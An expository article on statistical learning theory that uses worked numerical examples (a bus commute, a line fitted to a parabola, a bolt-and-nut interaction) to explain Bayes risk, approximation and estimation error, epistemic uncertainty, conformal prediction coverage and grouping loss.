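# Why the true risk minimiser, the empirical risk minimiser and the pointwise Bayes predictor can disagree, and what that says about model uncertainty

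## The three predictors and the gaps between them

In supervised learning, an algorithm takes examples, each an input paired with its outcome, and returns a predictor, which is a rule for guessing the outcome of a new input. Spam filters are predictors, as are formulas that turn a patient's test results into a probability of disease. Almost all predictors make errors, for several reasons. The outcome may be partly random, so that no rule could foresee it. The algorithm may only be able to return rules of a certain form, such as straight lines, when the true relationship between input and outcome has another form. There may also be too few examples to show which rule of that form is best.

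Learning theory separates these sources by comparing three predictors. The pointwise Bayes predictor, f*, is the best possible rule of any form. The true risk minimiser, h*, is the best rule that the method can return. The empirical risk minimiser, ĥ, is the rule that fits the examples best, and it is the only one of the three that a learner can find from data alone. More examples tend to bring ĥ closer to h*, but they don't change the distance from h* to f*.

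### Loss, risk and the hypothesis space

Suppose a commuter wants to predict how long the morning bus ride will take. The input x is the weather, dry or wet, and the outcome y is the length of the ride in minutes. Six mornings in ten are dry. A dry ride takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 30 minutes with probability 0.2. Rain adds ten minutes, so a wet ride takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 40 minutes with probability 0.2. The commuter knows none of these figures and has only a log of ten rides.

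The weather and the ride times together follow a probability distribution P over pairs of input and outcome. The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from P and that new cases will come from the same P. It assumes nothing about the shape of P, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in their introduction to the field, *Statistical Learning Theory*. The theory applies equally whether outcomes vary because of recording errors or because the inputs don't fully determine them.

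A loss function ℓ(a, y) puts a price on guessing a when the outcome is y. Under squared loss the price is (a − y)², so a miss of two minutes costs 4 and a miss of ten costs 100. The risk of a predictor h is its expected loss on a new case, where E stands for the average over P:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this without knowing P. What a learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples in hand:

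R_emp(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The remaining ingredient is the hypothesis space H, the set of predictors that the method can return. It might contain all straight lines, or every setting of the weights in a neural network. The commuter's is tiny. She wants one number to remember, so her H contains only rules that give the same answer in all weathers. With these pieces in place, the definitions are short:

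- f*(x) = the guess a that minimises E[ℓ(a, y) | x], chosen separately for every x
- h* = the predictor h in H that minimises R(h)
- ĥ = the predictor h in H that minimises R_emp(h)

Under squared loss, the best prediction for a dry morning is the mean dry ride, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes, and for a wet morning it is 32. These two predictions make up f*, which is not in H. The best single number, h*, is the overall mean, 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 32 = 26. The log comes from a rainy fortnight. Its four dry rides took 20, 20, 20 and 30 minutes, and of its six wet rides, five took 30 and one took 40. The average of these ten rides fits them best, so ĥ is 28. Its average loss on the log is 36, while its risk on future mornings is 44. Some gap in this direction is normal, because the commuter chose 28 to fit those ten rides.

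### The best guess depends on the loss

The predictor f* depends on both the data distribution P and the loss, so changing the loss can change f* even when P stays the same.

For squared loss, the expected loss of a guess a at input x equals the variance of y at x plus the squared distance from a to the mean of y. Only the distance depends on a, so the mean is the best guess. On a dry morning the mean is 22 minutes, a ride length that never occurs. With absolute loss, |a − y|, raising the guess by a minute adds a minute to the loss if the ride is shorter than the guess and subtracts one if it is longer, so the best guess is the median, which is 20 minutes on a dry morning.

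The usual loss for classification is 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best guess is then the most probable category. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, a classifier predicts a person's sex from their height, and someone 1.70 metres tall is male with probability 0.6. The best classifier predicts "male" for everyone of that height and is wrong for 40 per cent of them.

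Often the prediction is itself a probability distribution q over the possible outcomes, and the loss has to reward reporting the true probabilities. A strictly proper scoring rule does this because its expected value is lowest only when q equals the true conditional distribution p(y | x). One example is log loss, −log q(y). Its expected value is the entropy of p, which does not depend on q, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they are equal. Another is the Brier loss, the squared distance between q and a vector with a 1 at the actual outcome and 0 elsewhere. Under either rule, f*(x) is the whole distribution p(y | x), which for a dry bus ride assigns probability 0.8 to 20 minutes and 0.2 to 30 minutes.

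Whether there is a gap between two predictors depends on the choice of loss. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that has a true probability of 0.9 of showing a cat, where a model predicts 0.55. The model's expected log loss exceeds the best possible by 0.29 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and its expected Brier loss by 0.245. Its excess 0–1 loss is zero, because "cat" is still the more probable answer. A classifier can therefore match f* in every decision and still give badly wrong probabilities.

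### Splitting the risk

Subtracting and adding the risks of h* and f* gives an identity that holds for any loss:

R(ĥ) = R(f*) + [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)]

The term R(f*) is the Bayes risk, the loss that remains because the recorded inputs do not determine the outcome. The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra loss from restricting the predictor to H. The second is the estimation error, the extra loss from choosing the predictor with a finite sample. For the commuter, the sum is 44 = 16 + 24 + 4. The Bayes risk is 16 because ride times have a variance of 16 in either weather. The approximation error is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24 because the single guess of 26 differs from the mean ride time by 4 minutes on dry mornings and 6 on wet ones. Using 28 instead of 26 adds an estimation error of 2² = 4.

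Neither bracket can be negative. f* has the lowest possible expected loss at every input, so no predictor, including h*, has lower risk. h* has the lowest risk in H by definition, and ĥ belongs to H, so ĥ cannot have lower risk than h*. The Bayes risk and the approximation error are fixed once P, the loss and H are fixed. The estimation error is random, since a different ten rides would have given a different ĥ. With thousands of rides in the log, the commuter's number would settle near 26, and her risk would stay near 40 however many more rides she added.

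If the commuter enlarges H to allow one number for dry mornings and another for wet ones, H contains f* and the approximation error falls from 24 to zero. If she gave every combination of weather and weekday its own number, H would still contain f*, but ten working days would provide at most two rides for any combination and none for at least one. A number estimated from a single ride has an expected squared error of 16, compared with 4 for one average over ten rides. In general, a larger H tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error.

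### Why data closes the gap to h*

The law of large numbers is not enough to show that ĥ approaches h*. It guarantees that the empirical risk converges to the risk for a single rule fixed in advance. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the two risks of such a rule differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Neither result applies directly to ĥ, because the learner picks it after looking at the sample, for its low empirical risk there.

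von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case. Inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 above. A rule that memorises the training labels and answers +1 everywhere else has an empirical risk of zero, so it counts as an empirical risk minimiser over the space of all functions. On new inputs it is wrong half the time, however large the sample.

In the early 1960s, researchers disagreed about whether the law of large numbers for single rules was enough to justify minimising empirical risk. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015) credits Highleyman with first posing learning as the minimisation of empirical risk, in 1962, and with using that law to justify it. Two Moscow researchers, Khurgin and Loginov, derived sample sizes from the same reasoning. With no restriction on the rules, they calculated that about 300 observations were needed to come within 10 per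 cent of the true minimum, and about 10,000 to come within 1 per cent. Chervonenkis and his colleague Vladimir Vapnik, at the Institute of Control Sciences, had to review the paper. In the quarrel that followed in the summer of 1965, Chervonenkis objected that a person is very unlikely to meet someone with syphilis at random in Moscow but much more likely to at a venereal clinic, and that searching for the best rule is like going to the clinic. Khurgin complained that the reviewers were demanding uniform convergence, and they replied that they were.

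Uniform convergence means that the empirical risk comes close to the risk for all rules in H at once. When it holds, the rest takes a few lines. Write the estimation error as

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R_emp(ĥ)] + [R_emp(ĥ) − R_emp(h*)] + [R_emp(h*) − R(h*)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in H. Each outer bracket is at most the largest difference between risk and empirical risk anywhere in H, so the estimation error is at most twice that difference. If H has m members, the probability that the largest difference reaches ε is at most 2m·exp(−2nε²), which still goes to zero as n grows. For infinite H, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced m with a count of the different ways rules in H can label a finite sample. They announced this work in 1968 and gave fuller proofs in 1971. They also showed that uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient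 for empirical risk minimisation to succeed in this sense.

The derivation never uses f*. It guarantees that, with enough data, we will find the best rule in H, even if that rule predicts very badly.

Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, a short commentary on the 1968 announcement, argues that the lasting achievement was structural. In their later books the two authors split the case for any learning method into the approximation properties of the model, the estimation properties of the principle for choosing a rule, and the computational properties of the algorithm. Computation belongs in the list because training a large model rarely reaches ĥ. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, consider training that stops at some predictor h̃ whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. The risk then has a further term, the optimisation error:

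R(h̃) = R(f*) + [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h̃) − R(ĥ)]

Unlike the other two gaps, this one can be negative in a given training run, because ĥ minimises the empirical risk and not the risk. An algorithm that starts the commuter's guess at 20 and raises it gradually might stop at 27. The fit to the log is slightly worse than at 28 (37 against 36), but the risk is lower (41 against 44). Bottou and Bousquet define the term as an average over training sets and put its size at about ρ. They conclude that when computing time runs out before the examples do, it can be better to optimise roughly and use more data. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model on one example at a time, is a poor optimiser of the empirical risk but among the fastest ways to reach a low risk on new cases.

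### One prediction and the average over all of them

Everything so far concerns averages over inputs, but a person who receives a prediction wants to know how reliable that particular prediction is. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of a patient, who cares about the reliability of her own test result rather than the test's average reliability.

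The two can differ a good deal even in the bus example. A forecast of "20 to 30 minutes" is right on 92 per cent of all mornings, but on wet mornings it is right only 80 per cent of the time. The gaps between predictors behave in the same way:

| | Right guess f* | h* and its excess loss | ĥ and its excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry morning | 22 | 26, excess 16 | 28, excess 36 |
| Wet morning | 32 | 26, excess 36 | 28, excess 16 |
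| Average | | 24 | 28 |

The commuter's rainy log pushed her guess up, so ĥ is closer than h* to the right guess on wet mornings and further from it on dry ones. Estimation error is an average over all inputs and is never negative, but at a single input ĥ can have a lower expected loss than h*. Only f* is guaranteed to have the lowest expected loss at every input.

Paplhám and colleagues therefore define the quantities input by input. The regret at a given x is the expected loss of the model's prediction minus the expected loss of f*(x), and it is never negative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, a 2025 paper, calls the same difference excess risk and defines it as total risk minus Bayes risk. Computing either one requires the true conditional distribution, which an ordinary dataset with one outcome per input does not supply. Regret at a point is also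 a single number, so a regret of 16 on a wet morning is not enough to tell how much of it more data would remove and how much would require a different H.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and model uncertainty

An error is a fact about P, H and the sample, whereas uncertainty is what the learner does not know. Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

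Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) use the same definitions in their survey in *Machine Learning* and relate these kinds of uncertainty to the three predictors. The uncertainty about the outcome that remains even with full knowledge of P is aleatoric. The discrepancy between h* and f* reflects doubt about whether H is the right kind of space, which they call *model uncertainty*. The discrepancy between ĥ and h* reflects doubt about which member of H is best, which they call *approximation uncertainty*. Both are epistemic. They warn in a footnote that "model" here means the hypothesis space. Many writers use the word for a single trained predictor, and they tend to use "model uncertainty" for uncertainty about which h in H to pick, which is approximation uncertainty in the survey's terms.

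Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the learner records, because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only with the inputs available. Suppose the commuter's log had no column for the weather. With no input to condition on, the best possible guess is 26, so f* and h* coincide. The Bayes risk is then 40 and the approximation error is zero. Her guess of 28 still has a risk of 44, but 24 units of it are now aleatoric instead of epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap when the data have one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is an absolute notion.

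Nearly all technical work on the two epistemic parts has addressed approximation uncertainty. Bayesian methods, for example, express it as a probability distribution over the members of H. Doing the same for model uncertainty would require judging which of many candidate hypothesis spaces is right, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that this is feasible in practice. Most methods assume that H contains f*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this assumption safe for very flexible models such as neural networks, though later work disputes how much of the problem it resolves. Summer school slides by Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) still list model uncertainty as an open problem.

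### Crossed vocabulary

The word "approximation" can mislead readers because learning theory and Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey use it for different gaps. In learning theory, approximation error is the gap between h* and f*. In the survey, approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between ĥ and h*, which learning theory calls estimation error.

| Source of loss | Bus example | Learning theory | Hüllermeier and Waegeman |
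|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome varies given the inputs | 16 | Bayes risk | Aleatoric uncertainty |
| h* differs from f* | 24 | Approximation error | Model uncertainty (epistemic) |
| ĥ differs from h* | 4 | Estimation error | Approximation uncertainty (epistemic) |

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that some textbooks define approximation error as R(h*) itself, which includes the Bayes risk. By that definition, the commuter's approximation error would be 40. The use of "Bayes" also varies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's "Bayes classifier" is f* for 0–1 loss, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman call h* "the Bayes predictor" and add "pointwise" when they mean f*. Neither predictor has any special tie to Bayesian statistics.

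Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, define model uncertainty in yet another way. They average the trained predictor over possible training sets and random starting points, and define model uncertainty as the distance from that average to the truth. This includes the approximation error and any systematic error from training, such as the effect of penalising complex rules. They count only the scatter around the average as estimation uncertainty. This is close to the statistician's division into bias and variance. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf treat that division as another name for approximation and estimation error, but Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that the two divisions differ.

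## A straight line fitted to a curved relationship

The commuter's input had only two values, dry and wet, but we can also work out the same three terms exactly for least squares with a continuous input. Let X be uniform on [−1, 1] and let Y = X² + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.04, independent of X. An analyst who does not know this relationship fits a straight line under squared loss, so H is the set of all functions a + bx.

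### The best line is flat

The noise has mean zero, so the mean of Y at input x is x². Hence f*(x) = x², and the Bayes risk is the noise variance, 0.04.

We find h* by minimising E[(Y − a − bX)²] over a and b. Setting the derivatives to zero gives b = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) and a = E[Y] − b·E[X]. The covariance is E[X³], which is zero because positive and negative inputs cancel. The slope is therefore zero and the intercept is E[X²] = 1/3, so h*(x) = 1/3 for every x. An analyst who looked only at the slope would conclude that X does not help predict Y, although X accounts for 69 per cent of the variance of Y.

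At a given x, the excess loss of h* is (x² − 1/3)². It is zero near x = ±0.58, where the parabola crosses the line, 0.11 at the centre and 0.44 at the two ends. Its average is the approximation error:

E[(X² − 1/3)²] = E[X⁴] − (1/3)² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

This is more than twice the Bayes risk.

The best line also depends on where the inputs fall, whereas f* does not. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) points out that two studies of the same curved relationship can estimate different slopes only because their inputs cover different ranges. If X were uniform on [0, 1], the best line would be x − 1/6, with a slope of 1 instead of 0, and the approximation error would be 1/180, a sixteenth of its former size. Almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a narrow range, so data from such a range may not show that the line will fit badly outside it.

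### What more data changes

The estimation error depends on how far the fitted coefficients stray from the best ones. Write z = (1, x) for the vector that multiplies the coefficients, β* = (1/3, 0) for the coefficients of h*, and β̂ for the least-squares estimates. Two matrices are needed:

- Σ = E[ZZᵀ]
- Q = E[(Y − h*(X))² ZZᵀ]

Σ describes the spread of the inputs. Q weights the same products by the squared distance of each outcome from the best line.

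Let δ be the distance of an outcome from the best line, y − h*(x). The error β̂ − β* equals the inverse of the sample version of Σ times the sample average of zδ. That average has mean zero, because h* minimises the risk, and its covariance is Q/n. In a large sample the covariance of β̂ is therefore close to Σ⁻¹QΣ⁻¹/n. The excess risk of a fitted line over h* is (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β*), and its expected value is about

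tr(Σ⁻¹Q)/n

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves an upper bound on the expected excess risk with exactly this leading term. The bound needs some conditions on the distribution of the inputs, but it does not need the true relationship to be linear.

In this example the off-diagonal entries are zero by symmetry. The diagonal of Σ is 1 and 1/3. The expected squared distance from the best line at x is 0.04 + (x² − 1/3)², so the diagonal of Q is 0.04 + 4/45 and 0.04/3 + 44/945. This gives

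tr(Σ⁻¹Q)/n = (2 × 0.04 + 8/35)/n ≈ 0.309/n

| n | Bayes risk | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0889 | 0.0031 | 0.1320 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.0889 | 0.00031 | 0.1292 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.0889 | 0.00003 | 0.1289 |

A hundred times as much data lowers the total risk by about 2 per cent.

Noise in the outcomes contributes only 0.08 of the 0.309. The curvature contributes the other 8/35, about three quarters of the total. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two small, noiseless samples that lie exactly on a curve. The samples have different inputs, so their least-squares lines differ. If the true relationship were straight, both samples would give the same line.

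The analyst can draw a 95 per cent confidence band around the fitted line. The standard error of the line at x is √((0.129 + 0.539x²)/n), which leads to these bands when the fitted line is close to h*:

| n | Band at x = 0 (truth: 0) | Band at x = ±1 (truth: 1) | Share of inputs where the band contains x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.16 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 6% |
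| 10,000 | 0.33 ± 0.007 | 0.33 ± 0.016 | 2% |

At any given x, the band contains h*(x) in about 95 per cent of samples, so it is correct as a statement about h*. It is misleading only when read as a statement about the mean of Y at x, and more data makes that reading worse. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) likewise distinguishes the best approximation from the truth. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms, the band measures approximation uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

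### Curvature counted as noise

Suppose the analyst wants a probability distribution for Y and not just a single number. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on a straight line, with the same variance s² at every input. Under log loss the best line is again 1/3, and the best s² is the average squared distance of outcomes from it:

s² = 0.04 + 4/45 ≈ 0.129

This is 3.2 times the true noise variance, because the model can account for the misfit only through its noise term. If the analyst reports s² as aleatoric uncertainty, more than two thirds of the reported figure is approximation error, which a better H would remove. Neural networks that output a variance along with each prediction can inflate that variance in the same way.

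The resulting 95 per cent interval is 1/3 ± 1.96 × 0.359, or about (−0.37, 1.04), at every input. It covers about 96 per cent of new outcomes overall, so an analyst who checked only its overall coverage on fresh data would find no problem. But at x = ±1 the outcomes centre on 1, just below the top of the interval, and only 57 per cent fall inside. An analyst who knew the true distribution could use x² ± 0.39, which is little more than half as wide and covers 95 per cent of outcomes at every x.

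### Coverage on average and coverage at each input

Statisticians distinguish two guarantees that a 95 per cent interval might have. Let C(x) be the interval for input x and α the permitted miss rate, here 0.05.

- Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, averaged over inputs
- Conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

The line's interval has marginal coverage but not conditional coverage, like the commuter's forecast of "20 to 30 minutes", which did well on average but worse on wet mornings. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. With marginal coverage of 95 per cent, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they were right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate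 at 95 per cent. A classifier's calibration is also an average, taken over all cases given the same probability.

Marginal coverage is easy to obtain for any predictor, however poor, using a family of methods called conformal prediction. In split conformal prediction, the analyst fits a model ĥ on one part of the data and keeps the other part for calibration. She computes the absolute error |y − ĥ(x)| on each calibration case. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95 per cent, she takes the 95th smallest error, q, and uses ĥ(x) ± q as the interval for every new input. In general, for m calibration cases and target coverage 1 − α, q is the error with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

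The new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration cases, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds whatever the model or the shape of the distribution.

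The probability in this guarantee also averages over calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give lower coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, bounds the shortfall. With 10,000 calibration cases, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the interval's marginal coverage is about 93.5 per cent or more.

With a large sample and a straight line, the conformal interval in our example is 1/3 ± 0.68, or (−0.35, 1.01). The table compares its coverage with that of the Gaussian model:

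| Input | Gaussian model | Conformal |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 97% | 96% |
| x = ±0.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| x = ±0.8 | 98% | 97% |
| x = ±0.9 | 87% | 85% |
| x = ±1 | 57% | 53% |
| Average | 96% | 95% |

The conformal interval meets its coverage target exactly, but coverage at the ends is slightly worse than with the Gaussian interval. The Gaussian interval covered a little too much on average, so calibration narrowed it at every input, including those where coverage was already too low.

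More data would not help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove that if the fitted model converges to a fixed function as the sample grows, the coverage at each x also converges, under mild conditions on the noise. The limit at a particular x can differ from 95 per cent because the fitted function has the wrong shape, as here, or because the noise varies with x while the interval's width does not.

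### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

When the inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage at every x while, like conformal prediction, assuming nothing about the distribution. Vovk proved this by adapting an argument of Lei and Wasserman. In regression, whatever the true distribution, a method with this guarantee must give a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 95 per cent at almost every input. In classification, the set must include each possible label with at least that probability, so it will usually contain nearly all of them.

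The reason is that a finite sample leaves gaps between the inputs. Suppose a tiny window around x = 0.5 contains one input in a million. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. A second distribution could be identical to the first except that outcomes inside the window centre on 50 instead of 0.25. Samples from the two distributions almost always look the same, so the method must almost always return the same interval for both. To cover the outcome under the second distribution, that interval has to contain 50. The same argument works for 5,000 or any other number, so the interval cannot be bounded, even if the first distribution is the true one.

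The argument fails when a single input value has positive probability, since a large sample will then contain many examples of it. The commuter has only two kinds of weather, so she could calibrate one interval on her dry rides and another on her wet ones. Vovk extends this to any categories, showing that an analyst who calibrates within each category gets marginal coverage within each. In the line example, one category might be the outermost tenth of inputs, those beyond ±0.9, where the ordinary conformal interval covers 70 per cent of outcomes. Separate calibration would widen the interval for that group to 1/3 ± 0.91 and raise its coverage to 95 per cent, although coverage at exactly ±1 would be only 89 per cent.

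The analyst has to name such categories in advance. Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could instead protect every group above a certain size, such as every group making up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way is to use intervals that miss at most 0.5 per cent of all outcomes. Even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 5 per cent. With the straight line, this means using 1/3 ± 0.93 for every input, not only for those near the ends. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method offering this protection can have an essentially shorter expected interval length than this kind of solution. Shorter intervals may be possible if the groups are of a restricted kind, such as patients within a certain distance of one another. How much shorter depends on how rich the collection of groups is.

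### What marginal coverage still implies

Marginal coverage still limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that if the average miss rate is at most α, then at most a fraction δ of inputs can have a miss rate above α/δ. At a 95 per cent target, at least 90 per cent of inputs must have coverage of 50 per cent or more. For 95 per cent of inputs, the guaranteed coverage falls to zero, so the bound does not conflict with the impossibility result.

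Colombo also gives a bound that uses the variance of coverage across inputs. For the conformal interval around the line, this variance is about 0.008, and the bound raises the coverage guaranteed for 90 per cent of inputs from 50 to 67 per cent, compared with a true figure of 85 per cent. But the analyst has to estimate the variance. Colombo did this on four standard datasets by averaging over a few neighbouring cases, and his estimates lay between 0.007 and 0.015. An average of eight hits and misses has a sampling variance of about 0.006 even if coverage is 95 per cent everywhere, so much of the variance he estimated may be noise.

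Researchers have also recently looked for the inputs where coverage fails. They use fresh data to train a classifier that predicts from x whether each interval contains its outcome. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes that conditional coverage fails if and only if some classifier can make this prediction with lower risk than a constant forecast of 95 per cent. In the line example, the constant forecast has a squared loss of 0.0475, and a classifier that predicted the true coverage at each x would reduce this to about 0.039.

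Zhou and colleagues use the same idea to estimate coverage at each input. In a simulation with 50 input variables, only one of which affected the noise level, their estimates were off by 0.024 on average. They acknowledge that, for an arbitrary method, this task could be as hard as learning the whole conditional distribution of Y. A classifier may also find no pattern in the misses because it lacks the right features, which was the analyst's original problem with the straight line.

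Conditional coverage becomes possible, at least approximately, once the analyst assumes that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with x. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes two main approaches. One changes the error score, for instance by fitting upper and lower quantiles that vary with x. The other gives more weight to calibration cases near the new input. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) derives a coverage bound at a chosen input for a nearest-neighbour version of the second approach, under local regularity conditions. The bound also holds at the boundary of the input range.

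Local calibration corrects the interval's coverage but leaves it centred on the straight line. Near x = 1, outcomes lie about 0.67 above the line, so a symmetric interval needs a half-width of about 1.00 to cover 95 per cent of them. It would run from −0.66 to 1.33, which is two and a half times the necessary width, and most of it would lie where outcomes almost never occur.

### Adding the missing term

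Now let the analyst add x² to the model, so that H contains all functions a + bx + cx². The best member is a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, which is f* itself, and the approximation error falls from 0.089 to zero. The vector z is now (1, x, x²), and the distance of an outcome from h* is pure noise with variance 0.04. So Q = 0.04Σ, and the estimation error is

tr(Σ⁻¹Q)/n = 3 × 0.04/n = 0.12/n

| n | Line: risk above the Bayes risk | Parabola: risk above the Bayes risk |
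|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0920 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.0892 | 0.00012 |
| 10,000 | 0.0889 | 0.000012 |

A larger H usually raises the estimation error, but here the error falls from 0.309/n to 0.12/n. Estimating the extra coefficient adds 0.04/n, while removing the curvature from the residuals subtracts 0.229/n. A better estimator could improve on this only slightly. Mourtada shows that when the model is correct, no method has a lower worst-case expected excess risk than least squares, and that this worst-case risk is at least 0.12/(n − 2) here, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

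If the data were noisy enough, the line would predict better on average than the parabola, although H would still not contain f*. With 100 examples, this would happen at a noise variance above about 9, because estimating a third coefficient would then add more error than the flat line's fixed error of 0.089.

The stated probabilities also improve, because the fitted variance approaches 0.04 and the 95 per cent interval approaches x² ± 0.39, which has the right coverage at every input. This depends on the noise having constant variance. If the variance changed with x, a parabola fitted with a single variance would cover too many outcomes where the noise is small and too few where it is large, even if its mean were correct everywhere.

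The analyst also has to add the right term. If she had added x³ instead of x², the best member of H would still be the constant 1/3, because neither x nor x³ is correlated with x², and the approximation error would still be 4/45. With one input, she could find the right term by plotting the residuals, which would form a clear U shape. With many inputs, plots and tests of the residuals are less dependable. Buja and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Mammen which implies, roughly, that residuals from a model with many input variables tend to follow whatever distribution the model assumes, whether or not the true errors do.

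## A classifier that misses an interaction between two features

A plot of the residuals would have shown the analyst what her straight line missed, but an interaction between features is easier to overlook. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Both may then appear useless in a model that only adds up their separate effects.

Suppose a factory fastens plates with bolts and nuts. Each bolt and each nut comes independently from supplier A or supplier B with equal probability. The suppliers cut their threads slightly differently, so a joint loosens within a year with probability 0.9 if its bolt and nut come from different suppliers, and 0.1 if they come from the same one. Let X₁ be 1 if the bolt comes from B and 0 if it comes from A, define X₂ the same way for the nut, and let Y be 1 if the joint loosens within a year and 0 otherwise.

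### The best logistic model ignores both features

Logistic regression without an interaction term predicts the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)))

and H is the set of all such functions. To find h* under log loss, we set the derivatives of the risk with respect to a, b₁ and b₂ to zero:

- E[Y − p(X)] = 0
- E[X₁(Y − p(X))] = 0
- E[X₂(Y − p(X))] = 0

These conditions require the average forecast to equal the frequency of loosening among all joints, among joints with B bolts and among joints with B nuts. That frequency is 0.5 in all three groups, because half the joints in each are mismatched. Setting all three coefficients to zero gives a forecast of 0.5 for every joint, which meets every condition. The risk is strictly convex in the coefficients, so this is the only solution.

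| Bolt | Nut | True probability, f* | Best logistic forecast, h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats whichever label occurs. The expected loss of f* is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats. The approximation error is the difference, 0.368 nats, which is more than half of the forecast's loss.

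The estimation error is tiny by comparison. Let Z = (1, X₁, X₂), A = E[p(1 − p)ZZᵀ] and B = E[(Y − p)²ZZᵀ], with p taken from h*. In a large sample, the expected excess loss of ĥ over h* is about tr(A⁻¹B)/(2n), excluding rare samples in which the coefficients diverge. Here p = 0.5, so p(1 − p) and (Y − p)² both equal 0.25, whether or not the joint loosens. A and B are therefore equal, the trace is 3, and the estimation error is about 3/(2n), or 0.0015 nats with 1,000 joints.

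Adding the product x₁x₂ to the model puts f* in H, so the approximation error falls to zero, while the estimation error rises only to 4/(2n). But the analyst has to think of adding it, and the coefficients fitted without it are both close to zero, as they would be if suppliers didn't matter.

### What calibration cannot detect

The forecasts of h* are perfectly calibrated, because every joint gets a probability of 0.5 and half of them loosen. Yet each forecast differs from the joint's true probability of loosening by 0.4.

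Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, separate out the part of the loss that calibration misses. Let S be the forecast, C the frequency of positive outcomes among cases with that same forecast, and Q the true probability given the inputs. For a proper scoring rule, let d(u, v) be the extra expected loss from reporting u when the truth is v. Then

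expected loss = E[d(S, C)] + E[d(C, Q)] + Bayes risk

The term E[d(S, C)] is the calibration loss. The term E[d(C, Q)] is the *grouping loss*, which arises when a model gives the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. For the joints, S and C are both 0.5, so the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is the full 0.368 nats.

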